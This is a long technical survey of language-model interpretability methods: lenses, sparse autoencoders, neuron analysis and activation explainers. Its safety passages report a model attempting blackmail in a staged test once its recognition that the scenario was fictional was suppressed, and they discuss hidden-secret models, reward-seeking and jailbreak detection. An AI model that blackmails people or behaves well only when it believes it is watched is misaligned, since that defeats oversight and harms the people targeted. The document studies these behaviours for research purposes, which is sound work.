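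Other tasks did not depend on these directions. When the researchers replaced the direction for Spanish with the one for French, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification.

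### How much of an activation the lens can read

Some sum of J-lens directions can reproduce almost any activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that these restricted sums can produce. They chose 25 by adding directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would.

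The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Most of the variation therefore lies outside the few word directions active at that moment. As *J-Space* points out, this does not mean that the J-space has a tenth of the dimensions or a tenth of the information.

Yet this small part had most of the effect on reasoning. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers computed a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept. They then split each direction into a J-space part, with roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the J-space at its original values, so that later layers could not copy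 the concept back into it, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. Ranking directions by variance would have put the less important part first.

The lens gave coherent words only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers it returned mostly noise, and in later layers it returned the next word. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether early layers contain no such concepts or whether the lens fails to read them because the averaged derivative has to span many more layers there.

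### Objections to the workspace paper

Nanda accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and he reproduced the main results in Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about the J-space's properties, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

He also considers a simpler explanation for the two-step results. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country might then change the answer only because the direction for France resembles the direction for Paris. If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should take effect at the same layers. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier,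 which counts against the simpler explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation could still be right for some questions.

His most practical objection is that the lens will miss some concepts and give false positives for others. It has one direction per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black", and it has no single entry for twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. The concepts it can show also depend on the tokeniser. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", which no single token covers in an English vocabulary, and Nanda's team found these Chinese tokens in the lens output for ambiguous sentences.

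Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, they averaged activations from passages where it was the natural next word, then computed the same kind of discriminant direction a probe uses. The lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but it sometimes skipped to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

Nanda also questions a safety experiment. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading it. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda suggests that the intervention may mainly stop the model from writing these words, and that what it writes affects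 what it does next. Consistent with this, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 71% of runs before the intervention and 3% after it. He still expects some real effect, but recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses more than for confirming them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find features that have no single-word name, because it learns its own directions from the activations. It usually learns many more directions than the stream has dimensions, and it relies on the assumption from the discussion of superposition that only a few features are active at once. For an activation $x$, it computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and then rebuilds the activation:

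$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, with length 1. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. It also makes every strength too low. If the true strength of a lone feature is 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is smallest at 2.5. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths.

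To train an SAE, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, saves activations from one layer, and adjusts the SAE's weights over many batches. The researcher also chooses the number of features, which can run to millions, and the sparsity, both of which affect the result. The J-lens needs much less preparation, and its directions are already paired with words.

The researcher still has to name the SAE's features. The usual method is to collect the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they share. Language models now do much of this, following a procedure that *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced for neurons. A model first reads the top passages and proposes an explanation. Using only that explanation, a model then predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on each token of other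 text. The explanation's score depends on how well these predictions match the real activations.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. A feature that is most active on legal contracts may also be weakly active on any formal text, so a name based only on the strongest cases would be too narrow. Researchers can catch this mistake by testing the name on passages sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, including zero.

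The J-lens is another source of names. When Gurnee and colleagues passed SAE directions through it, one feature, active on phrases such as "strictly positive", gave "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". But at most about 15% of features were sharply tied to a few words in this way, once the researchers had excluded those that simply predict the next token. For a feature that tracked the variable in a countdown loop, the lens returned unrelated words.

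### Known faults of sparse autoencoders

An SAE's reconstruction omits part of the model's activations, and the omitted part can affect the model's predictions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

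The features also depend on the size of the SAE. A small SAE may have a single feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra, geometry and proofs. This is called feature splitting, and it means there is no obvious size at which the list of features is complete or correct.

In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, describes a feature for words beginning with S that was inactive on "short", because a feature for that word already included the first-letter information. Absorption lowers the training penalty. Two features at right angles, each with strength 1, add 2 to the penalty, but one feature pointing along their sum adds only 1.41. A researcher who relied on the feature's name would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented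 the first letter of "short".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have no feature for some of the model's concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features included features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept.

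SAEs also split curved structures into separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits calculations such as "two days after Saturday". An SAE may give each day its own direction, and the resulting list of seven features doesn't show that Sunday comes between Saturday and Monday. The researchers recovered the circle by grouping related SAE directions and examining each group together. Another concern is that SAEs find features that look interpretable even in networks with random weights (see the section on spurious patterns).

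### Comparisons with simple probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features were better than raw activations for detecting known concepts. It compared probes trained on small sets of SAE features with standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, using 113 classification datasets. The tests included conditions that should favour a short list of meaningful features, such as few examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

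In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reached a similar result for one safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of attack, but probes limited to a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the new attacks.

These results show that a researcher with labels should start with a simple probe. They are less relevant to exploration, because a probe cannot find a concept that the researcher has not thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Nanda now regards SAEs and the J-lens as similarly useful. He expects SAEs to find more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant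 ones.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

A more basic problem is that the patterns PCA, clustering and SAEs find in recorded activations may come from the data and play no part in the model's computation. Suppose a model receives a person's height and weight and uses each separately. Height and weight are correlated in people, so they will be correlated in the activations, and PCA will find a direction for overall body size. The recorded activations alone would not show that the model never uses body size.

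An unsupervised method can also capture the right information but divide it differently from the way the model uses it. Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape independently. An SAE could learn one feature for each of the four combinations, with one active per object, or two colour features and two shape features, with two active per object. The sparsity penalty can favour the four combinations even though the model uses colour and shape separately. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, the penalty can instead favour separate features, because they need six active entries and combinations need nine. In both cases the division depends on sparsity, which need not match how later layers use the information.

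Some patterns in activations are by-products of a calculation. Ten neurons can approximate $x^2$ if each computes a bent line and the next layer adds them with suitable weights. As $x$ changes, the ten activations trace a complicated path, which PCA or an SAE would divide into several directions. The next layer uses only one direction, the weighted sum that approximates $x^2$, and analysing the activations alone gives no reason to single it out.

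One reply is that if changing a direction has no effect on the output, the model does not use that direction. This intervention would show that the model does not use the body-size direction, if the researcher could change it without changing height or weight. It helps less with colour and shape, because adding a "red square" direction would affect the output even if the model has no "red square" unit.

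Another reply is that a description can be useful even if it doesn't match the model's own units. Someone who learns that a model has recognised a red square has learned something true, whether the model stores this as one feature or two. This is reasonable if the aim is to monitor the model, but in an explanation of how the model works, the wrong units can make a simple computation look like a complicated set of interactions.

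A third reply is to accept the objection and add information about what later layers do. Transcoders, for example, learn to predict a block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation, though their training can still favour sparse combinations such as "red square". Gradients also help in the $x^2$ example. If the output is $y = \sum_i w_i a_i$, then $\partial y / \partial a_i = w_i$ for every input, so the gradient points along the one direction that the next layer uses.

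The J-lens uses the same kind of information, since it averages derivatives through all the later layers, so it is less vulnerable to the objection than PCA or an ordinary SAE. But it describes only average effects on words across many texts, so it can miss a direction that the model uses for a narrow purpose and never verbalizes.

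## Do individual neurons mean anything?

Principal components and sparse autoencoders divide activations in ways that depend on the researcher's method and may not match how the model uses those activations. MLP neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train or choose them. But most researchers gave up on interpreting them several years ago because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A group of studies from 2026 presents evidence that individual neurons can be interpreted. The evidence is convincing for neurons that fire strongly on ordinary text, but the question is much less settled for weak activations and unusual inputs.

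### Why the architecture singles out neurons

Rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read from and write to it, leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so its coordinates have no assigned meaning. Rotating the neurons inside an MLP block changes what the block computes, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have the values (3, −1) and the function sets negative numbers to zero, which gives (3, 0). A quarter turn beforehand would change the pair to (1, 3), which the function would leave unchanged, and turning it back would give (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). No fixed adjustment to the later weights could correct this for every input.

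Researchers call axes of this kind a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with them. This alignment is not guaranteed, so a neuron may still have no simple meaning.

The basis is no longer privileged after the block's second matrix, which mixes the neurons together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often used the block's output coordinates as the "neurons". Those coordinates are as arbitrary as the stream's. To study neurons, a researcher has to record the longer vector just before the second matrix.

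### What a gated neuron computes

Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each one by three weight vectors. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream, the neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

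and the neuron adds $a\,w_{\mathrm{out}}$ to the stream. Swish returns roughly its input when that input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The output vector $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the same for every text, so the context can change only how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Effect on the stream |
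|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | Adds much of $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | Subtracts much of it |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | Subtracts a little |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | Adds a little |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 | Almost none |

In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate vector stands for "a verb comes next", while the input and output vectors both stand for the word "review". When the stream indicates that a verb comes next and already points towards "review", the neuron adds more of "review" to the stream. If the gate is open but the stream points away from "review", the activation is negative and the neuron pushes the stream further away. In many real neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly at right angles but still seem to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because the neuron fires strongly only when both kinds of evidence are present.

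Strong positive and strong negative activations therefore occur in different contexts and have opposite effects, so they need to be interpreted separately. Recent work calls them the neuron's two poles. Taking absolute values would mix the poles, and collecting only the most positive passages would miss the negative one. Which pole is positive is a convention, because reversing the signs of both $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

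Researchers can misread a neuron if they ignore the sign of its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w_{\mathrm{out}}$. A researcher who looked up the words matching $+w_{\mathrm{out}}$ would be checking the opposite direction from the one the neuron adds.

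Researchers can learn some of a neuron's behaviour from its weights, without running the model on any text. Gerstner and Schütze compared neurons' input and output vectors in 12 models. The median cosine similarity was positive in early-middle layers, where neurons tended to strengthen what they detected, and negative in the last layers, where they tended to remove it. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) scored neurons' weight vectors against every word in the vocabulary. For neurons with one coherent concept, the scores had high kurtosis, meaning that a few words scored far above or below the rest. Their method rotates a neuron's weights to raise the kurtosis, aiming to separate concepts that the neuron mixes.

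### How neurons lost favour

In early work on image models, researchers found neurons that responded to one recognisable kind of object, and then found others, called polysemantic neurons, that responded to several. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two more from the image classifier ResNet50. One was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

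The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about neurons, from superposition, one proposed explanation for it. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment under the post describes a hypothetical neuron that is more active when a system is warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but someone who had not heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic.

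*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gave further evidence against assigning each neuron a single meaning. In each of three datasets, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 shared an obvious theme, but the theme changed with the dataset. The neurons studied averaged about 2.5 such themes each.

The paper attributes the illusion partly to common text collections being narrow. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 3 on legal text and by 2 on text containing a date. The top passages would all contain dates in a collection of recipes and diaries, but would all be legal in a collection of undated contracts and poems. Either label would look convincing to a researcher who had tested only one collection.

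"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" is weaker evidence against interpreting individual MLP neurons than later citations suggest. The "neurons" it studied were coordinates of BERT's final 768-number output vector, which have no nonlinear function of their own, and random directions produced the illusion of a single meaning just as often. Its warning about datasets still applies to any unit that a researcher names from its top examples, because the top examples from another dataset may suggest a different meaning.

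Two attempts in 2023 to score how interpretable neurons are gave poor results, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which introduced automated neuron explanations, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

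Learned features looked like a promising alternative to neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that artificially activating a feature changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, and that the features were largely the same in different models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still gave polysemanticity as the reason the field moved away from neurons.

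### Circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features as units for building circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, so a good set of units should give small circuits. They used subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, a task with a clear answer. For example, after "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is".

1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
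2. Score each neuron by the change in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb.
3. Keep the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activation.
4. Measure, on 40 new pairs, how much of the preference survives.

If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, the fraction that survives is

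$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

For example, if the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing kept and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after averaging out the circuit and keeping everything else. It should be close to 0; otherwise, the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

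Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, which explains much of why neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons. SAE features still had a small advantage under the standard way of estimating gradients, but a newer method closed the gap by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing gradients. With this method, a circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Further tests on two Gemma models supported the conclusion. However, grammatical agreement in short template sentences is an easy case, and a small circuit may still be hard to interpret.

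To test readability, Arora and colleagues used two-step questions, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They used neuron descriptions from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024). *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* used a language model to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported quality similar to a human expert's on automated measures. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

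Changing the neurons' activations gives better evidence than the diagram, which was bound to look tidy because its neurons were chosen for their meaningful descriptions. When the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their names. With the "Texas" group suppressed, for example, the model named another state's capital. Changing the "state" group did not affect the top answer. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

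### Do most neurons have one main function?

Cammarata makes the strongest claim about neurons in general. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The essay attributes most of what still looks polysemantic to a process it calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one case starts responding to similar cases as well during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

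Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image results. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share to 99–100% without changing the model size or training data. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated concepts, smaller versions should have combined more of them. Instead, across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for cars where a larger model had several for different kinds of car. This is good evidence about one family of image models, but language models have many more concepts to represent, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

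*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same in language models. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the pressure to compress is much greater there. Adding superposition in the neurons would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's MLP weights into separate working parts, which found fewer parts than neurons. The argument allows for superposition in the residual stream, so readable neurons would not make the stream's coordinates readable.

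Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published the more detailed measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which would raise perplexity by about 6% if the loss started at 2.0. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

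Tigges and colleagues then defined a neuron's function by both its connections and the text that activates it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with by far the largest causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare tornado mode. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

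AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model that had read only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, recovered 73% of the restorable damage caused by ablating the neuron.
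- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Random text is an easy contrast, because a description as loose as "American places" would separate Colorado passages from most random ones. Passages about Utah or Nevada would be a harder and more informative test for a Colorado neuron. A judge with 95% accuracy on both classes would also be of little use if the neuron rarely fires. If it fires on one passage in 1,000, then among a million passages the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. The simulation result is more persuasive, since a vague description could not predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

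### Reading what a neuron adds

Most neuron descriptions cover only the texts that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published on its Alignment Science blog, also examined what neurons output by reading each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens. Some neurons that appear polysemantic from their inputs look more coherent when their outputs are considered. One neuron fires on text about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases. The automated description of when it fires does not mention "John".

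In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The usual measure is whether a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, and a neuron can do that while rarely contributing two unrelated concepts at once. The 1% figure also depends on the lens, which might miss a second concept that no single token expresses.

Shone and Dunlap addressed two other common objections. The first is that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related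 to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

### Thresholds and weak activations

The 90% estimate depends on how strong an activation must be to count. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron activates most strongly on passages about the Titanic and more weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. If the weaker activations count, the neuron has several related functions rather than one. Cammarata acknowledges this, adds that the share also varies with depth and with what counts as "one thing", and advises against relying on any single score.

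In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view, that polysemanticity is widespread. Their system breaks up the content that activates a neuron, clusters it into separate meanings, and revises an explanation of each meaning against the neuron's real activations. These explanations matched the activations much better than a single description did. The two groups may be describing many of the same neurons, since what Cammarata calls a main function with several offshoots could count as several meanings in *NeuronScope*. The evidence so far does not show which count is more useful for predicting what the model does.

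The case for ignoring weak activations rests on Goodfire's 2.9% result, which depends heavily on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that the experiment kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts but removed none from another expert that processes every token, so the model as a whole kept more than 7.8% of its active neurons.

The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. The Gemma 3 models are dense, meaning that every token uses the whole MLP. The share of neurons they needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, and the share also fell with size in the other three dense families. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed nearly three times Goodfire's share. It also needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the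 smallest, so a complete account of one token has to cover more neurons in larger models.

These results make it risky to describe only a neuron's most extreme activations. Goodfire's percentiles cover about 6% of a neuron's activations across texts, whereas inneratom-ai counts neurons within a single token, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a dense model that needs at least a fifth of its neurons on every token probably depends on many activations that such descriptions leave out. An average loss can also hide large errors on a few tokens, such as those that determine the result of a calculation.

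### Ordinary text and unusual text

The 2021 illusion showed that the label researchers give a neuron can depend on the dataset they use, and the new studies may have the same problem. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones: patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safety training. Safety researchers care most about such inputs because they want to anticipate behaviour that ordinary text does not reveal.

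A description could be accurate on 99% of web text and still fail on these inputs. Suppose a neuron fires on cooking instructions and also on a certain kind of jailbreak prompt. If the test collection contains no jailbreaks, the name "cooking" passes every test described so far. Goodfire's method of writing text to activate a neuron goes beyond the original collection, but it only tries the kinds of text that the description already suggests. A better check would be to search several very different collections for strong activations that the description fails to predict.

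### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested practical uses of neurons. They chose the neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, their descriptions and their lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. As with SAE features, a trained classifier is still the better detector when good labels exist, but neurons offer a low-effort way to start without them.

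Explaining a whole behaviour is harder than naming the neurons involved. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The circuit for the question about Dallas contained 257 neurons, of which only 23 had convenient descriptions. Even if the other 234 were each described accurately, researchers might still not know how they combine to produce "Austin". Better methods for grouping neurons would help, but each grouping reintroduces a choice by the researcher that studying neurons individually avoids.

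Neurons also cover only part of the computation. When Arora and colleagues trace influence from one neuron to another, they hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed for that text. The resulting diagram can show that information about Dallas reached the last token and activated a "Texas" neuron there, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

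## Can a language model translate activations into words?

An activation explainer is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in words. A researcher who uses one doesn't have to name each neuron, direction or sparse autoencoder feature and then work out how they combine. Researchers have used activation explainers to find things that other methods missed, but many of the explainers' specific statements are false.

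### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about a set of activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the target model, which is the model under study. A researcher uses it as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and save some of its activations.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
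3. Run the oracle on this prompt. Just after its second layer, add each saved activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the matching placeholder.

The addition uses the formula

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the saved activation but not its length, and activations from any layer are scaled to a size it can handle.

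The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target model's system prompt, the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the saved activations, which need no labels because any text supplies the answers

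The oracle's training activations all came from the original model. For the hardest tests, Karvonen and colleagues used fine-tuned versions with secrets that were not in the oracle's training data. In the Taboo test, for example, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, its lead was smaller, 59% against 52%. The oracle only matched an existing method at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on, though it needed no tuning for each model.

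### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can learn only from questions whose answers researchers already know. It also needs someone to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid both problems by learning to write open-ended descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two modified copies of the target model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes an explanation $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor $R$, reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error,

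$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the list of active features. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

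Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because an ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

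Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a closer reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its warm-start style.

The loss does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The explanations are in fluent English because of the warm start and the penalty, so their fluency is not evidence of accuracy. The warm start may also bias what the explanations contain, because it trains the verbaliser to imitate Claude's guesses about how a language model processes text.

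NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run, and each one covers only one layer. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so researchers usually read explanations for selected tokens.

### What the explanations revealed about Claude

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", normally ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation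 at the line break.

This steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. The experiment shows that the edited direction affects the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the model plans the rhyme, because a direction built from text about a mouse might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

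A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the activation might equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, since either would respond to the steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

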